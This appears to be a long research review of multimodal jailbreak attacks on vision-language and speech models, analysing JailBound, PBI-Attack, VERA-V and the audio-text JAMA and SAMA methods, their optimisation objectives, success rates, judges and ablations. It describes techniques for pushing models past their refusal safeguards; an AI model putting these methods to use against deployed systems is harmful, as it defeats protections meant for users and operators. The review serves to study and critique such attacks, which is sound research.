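The alignment term penalizes the distance between the current fused representation and a target, which is the original representation moved by $\varepsilon$ toward the safe side. The geometric term penalizes sideways movement so that the representation crosses the boundary directly. The semantic term penalizes large pixel changes and an incoherent suffix to keep the model answering the original request.

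As printed, the alignment term pushes the representation toward the safe side of the boundary, while the geometric term pushes it toward the unsafe side. One of the two terms probably has a misprinted sign, because removing the geometric term made the attack less successful.

JailBound updates both inputs in the same loop. PGD changes each pixel value by at most 8/255. For each of the 20 suffix tokens, JailBound moves the token's embedding a small step against the gradient, then picks the vocabulary token nearest to the result. Unlike GCG, it does not test candidate suffixes, so each step takes much less computation. But if the step is too small, the nearest token is still the current one, and the suffix does not change.

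### Measuring interaction inside the model

When an attack targets the first words of a reply, measuring its effect by the probability of a compliant opening can make the image and text appear to reinforce each other even if their effects only add in log-odds. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, a probability of 2%, and the image and the suffix each add 3. Either one alone raises the probability to 27%, and together they raise it to 88%. The combined gain is 86 points, compared with 50 for the sum of the separate gains, although neither input changed the other's effect on the log-odds.

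In the fused representation, the effects are vectors that researchers can compare directly. If the image alone shifts the representation by $\Delta_x$, the suffix alone by $\Delta_s$ and the pair by $\Delta_{xs}$, the interaction is

$$\Delta_{xs} - (\Delta_x + \Delta_s)$$

This quantity is zero if the effects add. It also shows whether two shifts partly cancel, as Zhang, Yi and Sang suspected in their work on Co-Attack. Song and colleagues optimize the fused representation but do not report these shifts, so the evidence for interaction in JailBound comes from success rates. Krishnan and colleagues later did a related analysis of speech models.

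### Joint and separate optimization

The white-box experiments use three open models and requests from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs each request with a related picture. The ablation includes single-input attacks and an attack in which Song and colleagues optimized the image and text separately.

| ASR, keyword judge | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna-13B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture and request | 73.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% |
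| Optimized suffix only | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| Optimized image only | 82.0% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Both, optimized separately | 88.3% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Both, optimized jointly | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

The jointly optimized pair beats the better single-input attack by 12 points on Llama, 25 on Qwen and 15 on MiniGPT-4. Combining two separately optimized inputs produces roughly half of each gain, and joint optimization adds the remaining 6, 11 and 6 points.

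These differences are too large to be chance variation between requests. Song and colleagues give the benchmark's size as 1,719, but the category percentages fit 1,175 requests in this experiment. With 1,175 requests, the gains from joint optimization are about 5 to 8 standard errors if the results are treated as independent. The gains are still 5 to 10 points in the eight clearly harmful categories, which exclude the advice and politics categories that complicated BAP's results.

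This is a closer test of joint optimization than the one by Wang, Hu and colleagues, whose separate image and suffix had different objectives. But Song and colleagues do not state the objective of their single-input attacks. If they used the same loss, each separate search was optimized to move the representation by the full distance $\varepsilon$. Combining the results could then move it by about $2\varepsilon$, well past the target, whereas a joint search divides the distance between the inputs. Aiming each separate search at half the distance would show whether overshooting explains part of the gap. Song and colleagues also report no sequential version, so adapting one input to the other, without adapting both to each other, might have been enough.

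Song and colleagues report 100 to 150 iterations on eight A100 GPUs but do not say whether they matched the computation between attacks. One backward pass gives the gradients for both inputs, so a joint iteration should take little more computation than a single-input one. If each search ran for the same number of iterations, the two separate searches together would have used about twice as much computation as the joint search. Unequal computation is therefore a less likely explanation here than in a GCG attack, but it cannot be ruled out without the missing iteration counts.

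### What the judge counted

These rates come from a keyword judge, and Llama-3.2's 73.1% rate without any attack shows how lenient that judge is. Lin and colleagues measured only 13% on the same model with a GCG suffix. They used other requests and optimized the suffix on another model, so their rate doesn't measure how strong a white-box attack would be. But an unmodified harmful request is unlikely to be so much more effective than one with an optimized suffix.

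The judge's list of refusal phrases is also puzzling because its more than 100 entries include ordinary words such as "public", "however", "note" and "cannot". Under the exact matching that Song and colleagues describe, a compliant answer about political lobbying would count as a failure if it contained the word "public". Yet 97.2% of MiniGPT-4's replies in that category counted as successes. Either the replies were unusually short or Song and colleagues applied the list differently.

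GPT-4o and human co-authors did rate usefulness from 0 to 5 in a separate ablation of the loss. The full attack's success rate matches the Qwen result above.

| Version of the loss | ASR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91.4% | 4.67 |
| Without the alignment term | 82.7% | 3.37 |
| Without the geometric term | 85.8% | 4.33 |
| Without the semantic term | 95.2% | 3.48 |

Removing the semantic term raises the ASR but makes the replies much less useful, so the keyword judge ranks the two versions in the wrong order. It could also misrank joint and separate optimization, for which Song and colleagues report no usefulness scores.

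A refusal scores 0, so if the 8.6% of replies that failed were refusals, the average could not exceed 4.57. The published average is 4.67, so it must cover a different set of replies, or the phrase list must have rejected some useful ones.

### Transfer to closed models

Song and colleagues also tested JailBound on three closed models from 2024 and early 2025. They compared it with VAJM, UMK and FigStep, which puts the request in an image as text without optimizing any pixels. Of these baselines, only VAJM optimizes a single input. The table also includes averages for the eight clearly harmful categories, calculated from the published category rates. Those rates are consistent with a total of 1,680 requests.

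| Attack | GPT-4o, all / harmful | Gemini 2.0 Flash, all / harmful | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 31.8% / 16.3% | 18.8% / 9.3% | 20.5% / 3.9% |
| VAJM | 28.5% / 14.2% | 38.0% / 23.8% | 24.5% / 8.3% |
| FigStep | 35.4% / 18.3% | 31.2% / 17.7% | 47.6% / 38.1% |
| UMK | 50.8% / 32.3% | 51.8% / 36.8% | 35.9% / 17.9% |
| JailBound | 75.2% / 66.5% | 70.1% / 68.5% | 56.5% / 38.2% |

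JailBound has a large lead on GPT-4o and Gemini. On Claude, its lead comes almost entirely from the advice and politics categories. In the eight harmful categories, it had 371 successes to FigStep's 370, and its success rate for illegal activity was 1.0%, no better than that of plain requests.

Several differences between the attacks could explain the leads. UMK and VAJM use one image for every request, while JailBound adapts its pair to each request and leaves the benchmark's related picture clearly visible. Its suffix is also meant to be fluent, which may help it transfer to other models. Song and colleagues do not name the surrogate model or report how well the separately optimized pair transfers, so it is unknown how much joint optimization contributed to these results.

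### Does the model have a boundary there?

Song and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the boundary is a property of the model. Their classifiers are almost perfectly accurate in the deeper layers. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL, activations differed clearly between true and false answers to yes-or-no questions about safety. They claim 100% classifier accuracy in every layer in the introduction, but report poor performance in layers 0 to 4 in the appendix.

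High accuracy does not show whether the classifiers detect harmful requests or predict refusals. Song and colleagues write that the model determines the safety labels, and they say MM-SafetyBench contains only harmful requests. If they used no other data, the "safe" examples must be harmful requests that the model answered, so the classifiers predict refusals. Elsewhere they say the classifiers separate safe from unsafe inputs, which would require harmless examples that they do not describe.

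The difference matters because a model can recognize harm without refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in text-only models. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request's activations changed the model's judgment of whether the request could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction made the model refuse but generally left that judgment unchanged. A post about the paper explains that the choice of token also matters. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt clustered by whether the model would refuse. Song and colleagues do not specify which position they used.

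A classifier might also learn the style of its dataset. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a classifier fitted to activations of the text-only Gemma-3-4b-it scored 98.8% on data like its training set, but 7.5% on HarmBench and 11.9% on AdvBench. Song and colleagues report no test on a second dataset. However, Xu and colleagues found their classifiers much less accurate on Alpaca, a model with no safety training, than on Vicuna and Llama-2. Wording alone would not explain that gap, so such classifiers probably detect something that safety training strengthens.

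Even a direction that reliably separates safe from unsafe inputs may have little influence on the reply. Karamat, Hassan and Chamon showed this for the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Safe and unsafe inputs were clearly separated in a late layer, but moving activations along the separating direction in layers 18 to 20 kept the refusal rate for unsafe inputs between 80% and 84%. In layers 7 to 10, the same kind of change moved the rate between 6% and 96%. JailBound's classifiers use fused activations rather than the image encoder's, so this result may not apply to them, but their accuracy doesn't show whether the directions they find influence the reply.

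Editing activations directly provides better evidence. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from the activations of text-only chat models largely disabled refusal, while adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Xu and colleagues used their fitted boundary to edit Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations and obtained useful answers to 92% of 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4. A linear direction can therefore control refusal in text models, and it may well still do so in vision-language models built on them.

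That still doesn't imply a single boundary. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds a different direction for each, although steering along any of them had broadly similar effects. So JailBound's classifiers could give the search a useful direction without locating the exact point where the model switches to refusing.

JailBound's success is indirect evidence that its directions relate to safety, because a new image and suffix change much more than the component of the activations along $v$. The layer ablation has the same limitation. On Qwen2.5-VL, guidance from all 28 layers gave an ASR of 91.4%, compared with 88.2% from the last ten and 82.8% from the last layer alone. More layers evidently help, but that could be because they constrain the search more closely, which they would do even if the directions had little to do with safety.

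Repeating the attack with random directions of the same length would test whether the fitted ones matter. Another test would be to restore only the component along $v$ to its original value in a successful attack. If the model then refused, crossing the fitted boundary would be a necessary part of that attack. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) describes a similar intervention, which changes only the component along a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL and leaves the image, prompt and weights unchanged. Song and colleagues do not report either test, or whether the attacks that crossed the boundary were the ones that succeeded.

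## PBI-Attack and VERA-V: joint search without the target's gradients

The attacks described so far all use gradients for at least the image. Black-box attackers don't have the target's gradients, but they can still search over images and text jointly if they can turn each reply into a score. PBI-Attack tries many changes to the image and the text and keeps those with the highest scores, while VERA-V uses the scores to train a language model that writes new inputs. Each score takes at least one query to the target, so the number of queries largely determines how much work a black-box search takes.

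### PBI-Attack looks for toxic replies

In *PBI-Attack*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) start with an open surrogate model, whose gradients are available. They change a photograph of a panda so that the surrogate's replies become more toxic and the photograph's representation moves closer to those of VAJM's derogatory sentences. It is unclear how they get a gradient for toxicity, because a separate classifier scores the finished reply. In an ablation they label this stage the VAJM baseline, so they may have used VAJM's objective in practice.

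The second stage needs only the target's replies:

$$s_{n+1} = s_n \,\Vert\, \arg\max_{a \in A} T(x_n,\, s_n \Vert a), \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n \oplus \arg\max_{r \in R_n} T(x_n \oplus r,\, s_{n+1})$$

Each round appends one of 400 ready-made suffixes, $A$, to the text $s_n$, then adds one of 50 random patterns, $R_n$, to the image $x_n$. $T$ is the average toxicity of ten replies, since a model can answer the same input differently each time. The alternating search stops when $T$ passes a threshold or the rounds run out. *BAMBA* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, used GCG and gradient descent at this point, although both need gradients.

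Testing all 450 candidates with ten replies each would take 4,500 queries per round. The success rate levelled off after nine rounds, so reaching that point would take 40,500 queries for a single request. Cheng and colleagues do not report the total number of queries. Their reported attack time of 123 seconds on MiniGPT-4 is hard to reconcile with this estimate, since they also write that each reply takes several seconds. The 27.9 hours they list as training time may include some of the search.

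PBI-Attack achieved an average ASR of 92.5% on the 2023 open models MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, using 520 AdvBench requests and GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. But each model served as its own surrogate, so the first stage had access to the target. When the surrogate was one of the other two models, the average was 77.7%, which is a fairer figure for a black-box attack.

With MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate, PBI-Attack reached 67.1% on Qwen-VL, 71.7% on a Google model and 63.2% on an OpenAI model, compared with 55.7%, 63.5% and 47.2% for the best competing attack on each. Cheng and colleagues give no version or test date for the two commercial models. The baselines do not include a text-only search guided by the target's replies, such as PAIR, which outscored UMK on InternVL2 in Chen and colleagues' tests.

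Both versions of the paper also report the same baseline result for Niu and colleagues' image attack, which scores 24.7% on the OpenAI model with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Yet the two versions list different OpenAI models, judges and numbers of requests, so identical results would be very unlikely if Cheng and colleagues reran the test.

### Toxicity is a rough guide to compliance

For most of these results, the toxicity score comes from Perspective API, a free Google service for moderating online comments. Its main score estimates whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Cheng and colleagues combine this score with seven others, including scores for insults, threats and flirtation.

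In the *BAMBA* version, a reply also counted as a successful jailbreak if its eight scores added up to more than 1.5, a threshold that Cheng and colleagues chose after 20 people voted on 100 samples. The search therefore maximized the same quantity that defined success. One of their three example sentences, which calls humanity a plague on the planet, scores 1.70, but oddly, it would not have counted as a jailbreak without the 0.38 it received for flirtation.

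The final version uses a separate judge to decide success, but the search still maximizes a toxicity score, which can miss harmful answers written in calm language. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that Perspective gave low scores to answers about terrorism, drugs and weapons that human raters, GPT-4 and a dedicated moderation model all considered harmful. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so the rest of a long answer has no effect on the search.

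Toxicity is a poor measure of compliance, but it can still be a useful search signal. Refusals are usually polite, so a search for toxic replies will tend to move away from them. Cheng and colleagues compared toxicity with a more familiar objective, the probability of harmful output. Toxicity did slightly better on MiniGPT-4 (94.9% against 93.9%) and InstructBLIP (93.2% against 90.6%), and clearly better on LLaVA (89.3% against 82.5%). It probably helps most with requests for hateful text and least with requests for calmly worded instructions, but they do not break down the results by type of request. In one of their printed examples of the attack, the model answers a request for a tutorial on manipulating people by describing the Milgram obedience experiment.

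The main experiments rely on Perspective, so nobody will be able to repeat them exactly after 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31 as Perspective's last day. Researchers can still use Detoxify, an open classifier that led to similar success rates when Cheng and colleagues used it to guide the search.

### The second stage helps, but the reason is unclear

Cheng and colleagues measured each stage's contribution by running the first stage alone and by starting the second stage from a randomly changed image.

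| Attack, ASR | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 27.9% | 28.4% | 15.6% |
| First stage only | 78.2% | 77.1% | 53.8% |
| Second stage from a random start | 74.4% | 73.7% | 50.6% |
| Both stages | 94.9% | 93.2% | 67.1% |

The second stage adds 13 to 17 points to the first stage's score. The gain on Qwen-VL is uncertain because Cheng and colleagues describe the first stage as equivalent to VAJM, but VAJM scores only 26.1% on that model in their main comparison.

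Neither ablation holds the image or the text fixed during the second stage, so changing only one of them, with the same number of queries, might have worked just as well. Image-only search can be effective without gradients. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) reports 83.0% on InstructBLIP, almost the same as PBI-Attack's 83.2% with MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate. The figures come from separate studies, so they don't show that the two attacks are equally strong.

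Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement over nine rounds to interaction between the image and the text. But each round also tests another 450 candidates, so the improvement could come from the extra attempts. A sequential version with the same total number of queries would remove only the back-and-forth.

Given 10 hours on MiniGPT-4, PBI-Attack reached 83.3%, slightly behind UMK at 85.4% and BAP at 84.3%. Given 20 hours, it reached 94.2%, while UMK rose only to 87.5% and BAP did not improve. PBI-Attack evidently makes better use of a long search, but this comparison also does not show whether it needs both inputs to do so.

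Some of the apparent progress in each round may also be luck. Averaging ten replies reduces random variation by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten, but even if all 400 suffixes were equally good, the highest of their averages would typically be about three standard deviations above the mean. Judging fresh replies to the finished pair would remove this bias, but Cheng and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

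Adding random noise to the image before the model processed it reduced PBI-Attack's success rate on MiniGPT-4 from 94.9% to 75.6%. The same defence reduced VAJM's rate from 83.8% to 40.4% and UMK's from 87.5% to 44.5%. UMK also uses optimized text, so text that keeps working when noise damages the image may not explain PBI-Attack's smaller drop. PBI-Attack's search is based on random image changes, which may favour images that tolerate noise.

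### VERA-V learns to write pairs

*VERA-V* describes a search with at most 40 queries per request. A small language model, Vicuna-7B, writes two pieces of text. A program renders one as an image of the text, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, turns the other into a scene. Both images go into a three-by-three grid with seven unrelated photographs meant to divide the target's attention. The target receives this grid with a written instruction that is the same for every request.

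Both optimized parts therefore reach the target through the image, and neither contains optimized pixel noise. The experiments can show whether written and pictorial cues work better together, but not whether an adversarial image strengthens an adversarial text prompt, which the UMK and PBI-Attack experiments test.

If $u$ is the text to render, $v$ is the description of the scene and $q_\theta(u,v)$ is the probability that the generator writes this pair, training maximizes

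$$\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim q_\theta}\big[\log J(u,v) + \log P(u,v) - \log q_\theta(u,v)\big]$$

$J$ is a judge's score for the target's reply, from 0 to 1. $P$ favours plausible text, and the last term rewards variety. The attacker can't compute a gradient through the target, but can compute one through the generator:

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} f(u_i,v_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(u_i,v_i)$$

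Here $f$ is the quantity in square brackets above. Each update makes high-scoring pairs more probable, and the target's reply affects the update only through its score. The generator writes eight pairs at a time ($B = 8$) for up to five steps, and the search stops at the first success.

The main experiment used 200 HarmBench requests to test two open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024. The paper gives no test dates. In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from HarmBench's classifier and the second from GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

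| Target | CS-DJ | VERA-V |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5% / 55.5% | 73.0% / 71.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.0% / 65.0% | 74.5% / 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% / 41.0% | 60.0% / 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 9.5% / 18.5% | 65.0% / 70.5% |

A related HarmBench classifier guided the search, so the second judge is a useful check, and VERA-V's rates are similar under it. The HarmBench figures are also fairly credible. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) found that the classifier agreed with human labels on 88.3% of replies in one of two tests.

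The comparison with CS-DJ is less even because CS-DJ makes one fixed input per request, while VERA-V can try 40 and learn from them. The paper also has no results for plain requests or for the fixed instruction alone, even though that instruction, like the one in JPS, tells the model to begin with a compliant opening.

### Written cues do most of the work

For the ablation, the researchers changed the contents of the grid and had the generator write new inputs for each version. Each version therefore had its own search, unlike tests that remove half of a finished image-text pair. The researchers used 50 HarmBench requests, with Qwen2.5-VL as the target.

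| Contents of the image | ASR |
|---|---|
| Unrelated photographs and two generated scenes | 34% |
| Unrelated photographs and one picture of text | 66% |
| Unrelated photographs and two pictures of text | 70% |
| One picture of text and one scene, no unrelated photographs | 65% |
| Unrelated photographs, one picture of text and one scene | 80% |

The version with two pictures of text is the best control because it has as many optimized parts as the full attack. Replacing one picture of text with a scene raises the ASR by 10 points, or five requests. That is about 1.2 standard errors if we treat the results as independent, so the evidence that a mixture works better is weak. The full attack's lead over two scenes is much clearer, at 46 points and about 5 standard errors. Rendered text evidently matters a great deal on this model, but the scene may add little.

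### Feedback matters more than the number of attempts

Random attempts alone can often succeed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues rendered requests as text in pictures and randomly varied the font, colour, size and position, without learning from earlier replies. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, they succeeded on 56% of requests with GPT-4o. Randomly changing the spelling and capitalization of typed requests succeeded on 87% with the same number of attempts.

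They found that success over $N$ attempts roughly followed

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model. A black-box success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. One success also doesn't show that an input works reliably. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful inputs, they got harmful replies only about 20% of the time.

*VERA-V* tests whether its results come from repeated attempts. The researchers froze the generator and let it write at least as many pairs as the full attack could use. On GPT-4o-mini, the frozen generator succeeded on 8% of 50 requests, compared with 66% for the trained one. Learning from the replies therefore accounts for most of the success on this model.

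The updates also have to be reliable. With a limit of 40 queries on Qwen2.5-VL, batches of eight pairs reached 80%, batches of four reached 72% and batches of two reached 36%. Smaller batches allow more updates, but each update is noisier because it relies on fewer scores.

This is better evidence about attempts than PBI-Attack's ablations, but it does not isolate the interaction between text and scene, because the frozen and trained generators both write the two together. Training separate generators for the text and the scene on the same scores, with neither seeing what the other writes, would show whether VERA-V has to coordinate them.

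## The same test with speech: JAMA and its sequential version

The most controlled published comparison of joint and single-input attacks uses audio instead of images. Krishnan and colleagues attacked speech models, which are language models that take audio and text, with a method they called the Joint Audio-text Multimodal Attack (JAMA). They also built a sequential version that takes much less computation. None of the image jailbreak studies above makes this comparison, so the audio results are the best available evidence on whether both inputs have to adapt to each other.

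### One loop and two controls

As in most image attacks, the attacker types the request. The audio is an unrelated clip. JAMA adds a suffix to the request and a small perturbation to the clip, and minimizes the affirmative-target loss averaged over eight AdvBench requests. It runs 1,000 steps of the loop introduced earlier, in which GCG tests suffixes (here 32 per step) with the latest audio in place. The audio step is

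$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\left(x_k - \eta\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rVert_2}\right)$$

Dividing by the gradient's length fixes the overall step size but lets audio samples with larger gradients move further. $\Pi$ keeps every sample within 0.001 of its original value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The text-only attack runs GCG without a clip, and the audio-only attack runs PGD without a suffix, with all other settings unchanged. Krishnan and colleagues ran the three attacks on Qwen2 Audio, Qwen2.5 Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and Gemma 3N, all open models from 2024 and 2025. Their clips were an audiobook reading, two telephone conversations and a piece of music. They tested each attack on 480 requests not used in the search, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They repeated each search with five random seeds, which shows how much the results vary between runs.

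The comparison between JAMA and the text-only attack lacks a control for the presence of audio. JAMA adds both a clip and the optimization of that clip, and an ordinary clip might have some effect by itself. *I am bad* (Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins, 2025) reports that unoptimized random noise succeeded on 8% of harmful prompts that the speech model SALMONN-7B otherwise refused. Testing the GCG suffix with an unmodified clip would show how much of JAMA's gain comes from optimizing the audio.

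JAMA's rates may also include replies that were harmful but off the subject, which Llama Guard 3 nearly always accepted in the JPS experiments.

### Large ratios and small baselines

With a 16-token suffix, the text-only attack succeeded on 90.9% of requests against Qwen2 Audio and 59% against Qwen2.5 Omni. Against Gemma 3N it reached only 3.0%, even with a 64-token suffix. The audio-only attack was consistently weaker than the text-only one. JAMA did better than either, and Krishnan and colleagues report an improvement of 1.5 to 20 times over the single-input attacks.

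Such ratios depend heavily on the rate in the denominator. In the text of their paper, Krishnan and colleagues give joint rates only for Qwen2.5 Omni, where the best pair reached 79%. The table compares that result with the highest possible ratio on Qwen2 Audio and with a hypothetical 20-point gain from Gemma 3N's starting rate.

| Case | Text only | Joint | Ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Omni, best pair | 59% | 79% | 1.3 | 20 points |
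| Qwen2 Audio, if every joint attack succeeded | 90.9% | 100% | 1.1 | 9.1 points |
| Invented gain from Gemma 3N's rate | 3.0% | 23.0% | 7.7 | 20 points |

A gain of 20 percentage points can give a ratio of 1.3 or 7.7, depending on the starting rate. The ratio is also unstable when the starting rate is low. A rate of 3.0% is about 14 successes in 480 requests, and another sample of requests could easily have given anything from 1.5% to 4.5%. The ratio in the invented case would then be between about 5 and 15.

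On both Qwen models, the best joint rate is less than 1.5 times the best text-only rate, so the published range must include comparisons with weaker settings, such as shorter suffixes or the audio-only attack.

The 20-point gain on Qwen2.5 Omni is large, about 7 standard errors for one run of 480 requests, assuming independent results. It slightly overstates JAMA's advantage, because the 79% is the best of many combinations of suffix and clip, while the text-only attack could vary only the suffix.

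A better text search might also narrow the gap. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists published GCG success rates on AdvBench ranging from 23.7% to 88% for the same model, Llama-2-7B. The narrow search width probably holds back the text-only attack here. It limits JAMA's suffix search equally, but optimized audio may partly make up for a poor suffix, in which case it would add less to a good one.

Krishnan and colleagues observed that a short suffix and a weak audio perturbation could succeed together even when each failed alone. They suggest that the two inputs act on complementary parts of the model's decision boundary. But additive effects can also produce this result, as in the log-odds example for JailBound.

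Gemma 3N gives better evidence of a real interaction, because audio alone had little effect on it. If the log-odds added, adding that audio to a suffix should also have had little effect, yet JAMA succeeded far more often with longer music clips. The main doubt is that a large change in the odds can look negligible when the success rate is near zero. For example, an increase from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten.

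### How weak is audio alone?

Krishnan and colleagues suspect that the speech encoder dampens small changes to the sound. The design of the attack matters too, since attacking the audio alone worked well on Qwen2 Audio when the clip was music.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the group behind JPS) also got a high success rate from audio alone on that model in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*. Their attack succeeded on 76.7% of 520 AdvBench requests, compared with 0.8% for unmodified recordings. But the recordings contained the harmful requests, and each had its own perturbation. The attack also ran for 3,000 steps and could change each sample by up to 0.01, ten times JAMA's limit.

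The evidence is mixed on whether the larger limit explains the high rate. When Chen and colleagues tried limits of 0.005 and 0.02, the finished attacks succeeded on only 32% and 40% of 50 requests, respectively. Gupta and colleagues varied the limit from 0.0001 to 0.1 on SALMONN-7B and found that looser limits did not tend to work better. Optimizing a separate perturbation for each request may matter more, since JAMA's audio has to work for every request.

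### Text early, audio later

To see how the joint search divides its effort, Krishnan and colleagues tracked the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\nabla_s \mathcal{L}\rVert_2 / N_s}{\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rVert_2 / N_x}$$

where $N_s$ and $N_x$ are the numbers of dimensions in the text and the audio. The text gradient was larger at first, and its share then declined.

The decline in $\rho$ is more informative than its level. If every partial derivative had the same size, $\rho$ would equal $\sqrt{N_x/N_s}$, so a value above 1 may only mean that the audio has more dimensions. The two gradients also have different units, since one measures sensitivity to token embeddings and the other to sound pressure. A larger gradient doesn't make either input change more, because PGD rescales the audio gradient to a fixed length and GCG uses the text gradient only to list promising token swaps.

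The loss curves are better evidence. On Qwen2.5 Omni, the text-only loss dropped steeply and levelled off within a few hundred steps, while the audio-only loss fell slowly throughout. JAMA's loss dropped steeply at first and then declined slowly, as one would expect if the suffix accounted for most of the early drop.

Researchers could directly measure how much each half of a step contributes by recording the loss before and after it. Wang, Ji and colleagues did this for the suffix in UMK and found that the suffix updates still lowered the loss late in the run. The text may therefore keep contributing after its share of the gradient has declined.

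### What separable activations can prove

Krishnan and colleagues also recorded last-layer activations for four versions of each input: the request with the unmodified clip, and the same input with the pair's suffix, its audio perturbation, or both added. They reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and trained a linear classifier to tell the four versions apart. For the most successful pairs, the classifier reached 99% accuracy using two components.

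This shows that the suffix and the audio change the activations in different ways, and that the full pair has a different effect from either one alone. It doesn't show that the two interact. Suppose their shifts add, so that the interaction defined for JailBound is zero. If the shifts point in different directions, the centres of the four groups form a parallelogram, which fits in two dimensions, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other three. Additive effects could therefore produce the same 99% accuracy.

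The classifier may not be detecting anything related to jailbreaking either. Only some of the inputs contain a suffix, and a harmless suffix might be just as easy to recognize. Krishnan and colleagues report no control with harmless suffixes, and they found no clear separation between JAMA attacks that succeeded and those that failed. Distance is also a poor guide to success. The audio perturbation moved the activations further from those of the unattacked input than the suffix did, although audio was the weaker attack.

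The groups were further apart for the Qwen2.5 Omni pair that succeeded 79% of the time than for one that succeeded 49%. But longer suffixes and clips increase both the shift in activations and the success rate, so the separation may not cause the attacks to succeed.

Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with audio alone. They removed one frequency band at a time from the perturbation and measured how far the model's audio activations moved. At every layer, removing the bands that moved the activations more also reduced the attack's success more, even after adjusting for each band's energy. They then copied activations from one run into another to look for a layer that caused the jailbreak, but did not find one, so they describe the result as an association.

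### Optimizing the suffix first

If the suffix does most of its work early, the two searches may not have to run together. The Sequential Audio-text Multimodal Attack (SAMA) tests this idea. It runs GCG for 1,000 steps without audio and keeps the best suffix. It then adds the clip and runs PGD for 1,000 steps with that suffix fixed:

$$s^{*} \approx \arg\min_{s}\mathcal{L}(\varnothing, s), \qquad x^{*} \approx \arg\min_{x}\mathcal{L}(x, s^{*})$$

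Each input receives as many updates as in JAMA. The audio adapts to the suffix, but the suffix never adapts to the audio.

SAMA's success rate was about 10 points lower than JAMA's on average. The gap narrowed as the suffix grew longer, and the methods performed similarly when both the suffix and the clip were long. SAMA's loss levelled off during the text stage, started falling again when the audio search began, and ended at about the same value as JAMA's. Optimizing the audio can evidently lower the loss further after GCG has stopped improving the suffix.

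SAMA sometimes beat JAMA, by about 20 points in the best settings with telephone speech on Gemma 3N. Since a joint search could in principle find any pair that a sequential search finds, JAMA must have searched less effectively in those cases. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the text and audio gradients sometimes oppose each other, much as separately made changes partly cancelled in the Co-Attack study. JAMA's suffix search may also be less effective because GCG chooses each suffix for the current audio, which PGD then changes. No one has directly tested either explanation yet.

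SAMA also took a quarter to a sixth of JAMA's computing time, measured with an eight-token suffix and a four-second clip on one H100 GPU. Most of the difference comes from the forward passes GCG uses to test candidate suffixes. JAMA includes the audio in every test, while SAMA tests the suffix as text alone and processes audio only in the PGD stage. The size of the difference may depend on the code, since a program could encode the clip once per step and reuse the result for all 32 candidates.

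Krishnan and colleagues gave both methods the same number of updates per input, but JAMA takes four to six times as long to run. In that time, an attacker could run SAMA repeatedly with different seeds and keep the pair with the lowest training loss, or search more widely for the suffix. Either approach might close much of the 10-point gap.

Simultaneous updates therefore seem useful but often unnecessary. They probably matter most for short suffixes, which Wang, Hu and colleagues hoped would be harder for text filters to detect. With a long suffix, adapting the audio to the text achieves nearly as much as adapting each to the other. The JPS results are consistent with this, since nearly all of that attack's improvement came in the first of five rounds.

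The experiments do not show whether the audio has to adapt to the suffix. Krishnan and colleagues had already optimized suffixes and audio separately for their single-input attacks, but they do not report combining those suffixes with that audio. In the JailBound ablation, separately optimized inputs achieved roughly half of the joint attack's gain over the better single input, so some adaptation probably helps.

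### From audio to images

Gupta and colleagues argue that audio attacks need separate study because sound unfolds over time, models usually convert it into a spectrogram (a map of its frequencies over time), and people notice different kinds of distortion in sounds than in pictures.

The findings about the search depend least on these differences. Audio samples can be adjusted in small steps, as pixels can, so the suffix could also contribute most early in an image attack. A sequential search would also save computation with images, though the amount depends on how many positions the image takes up and how much computation it takes to encode. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models with a Multimodal Attack* describes a method that combines PGD and GCG for images, so the same comparison could be made there.

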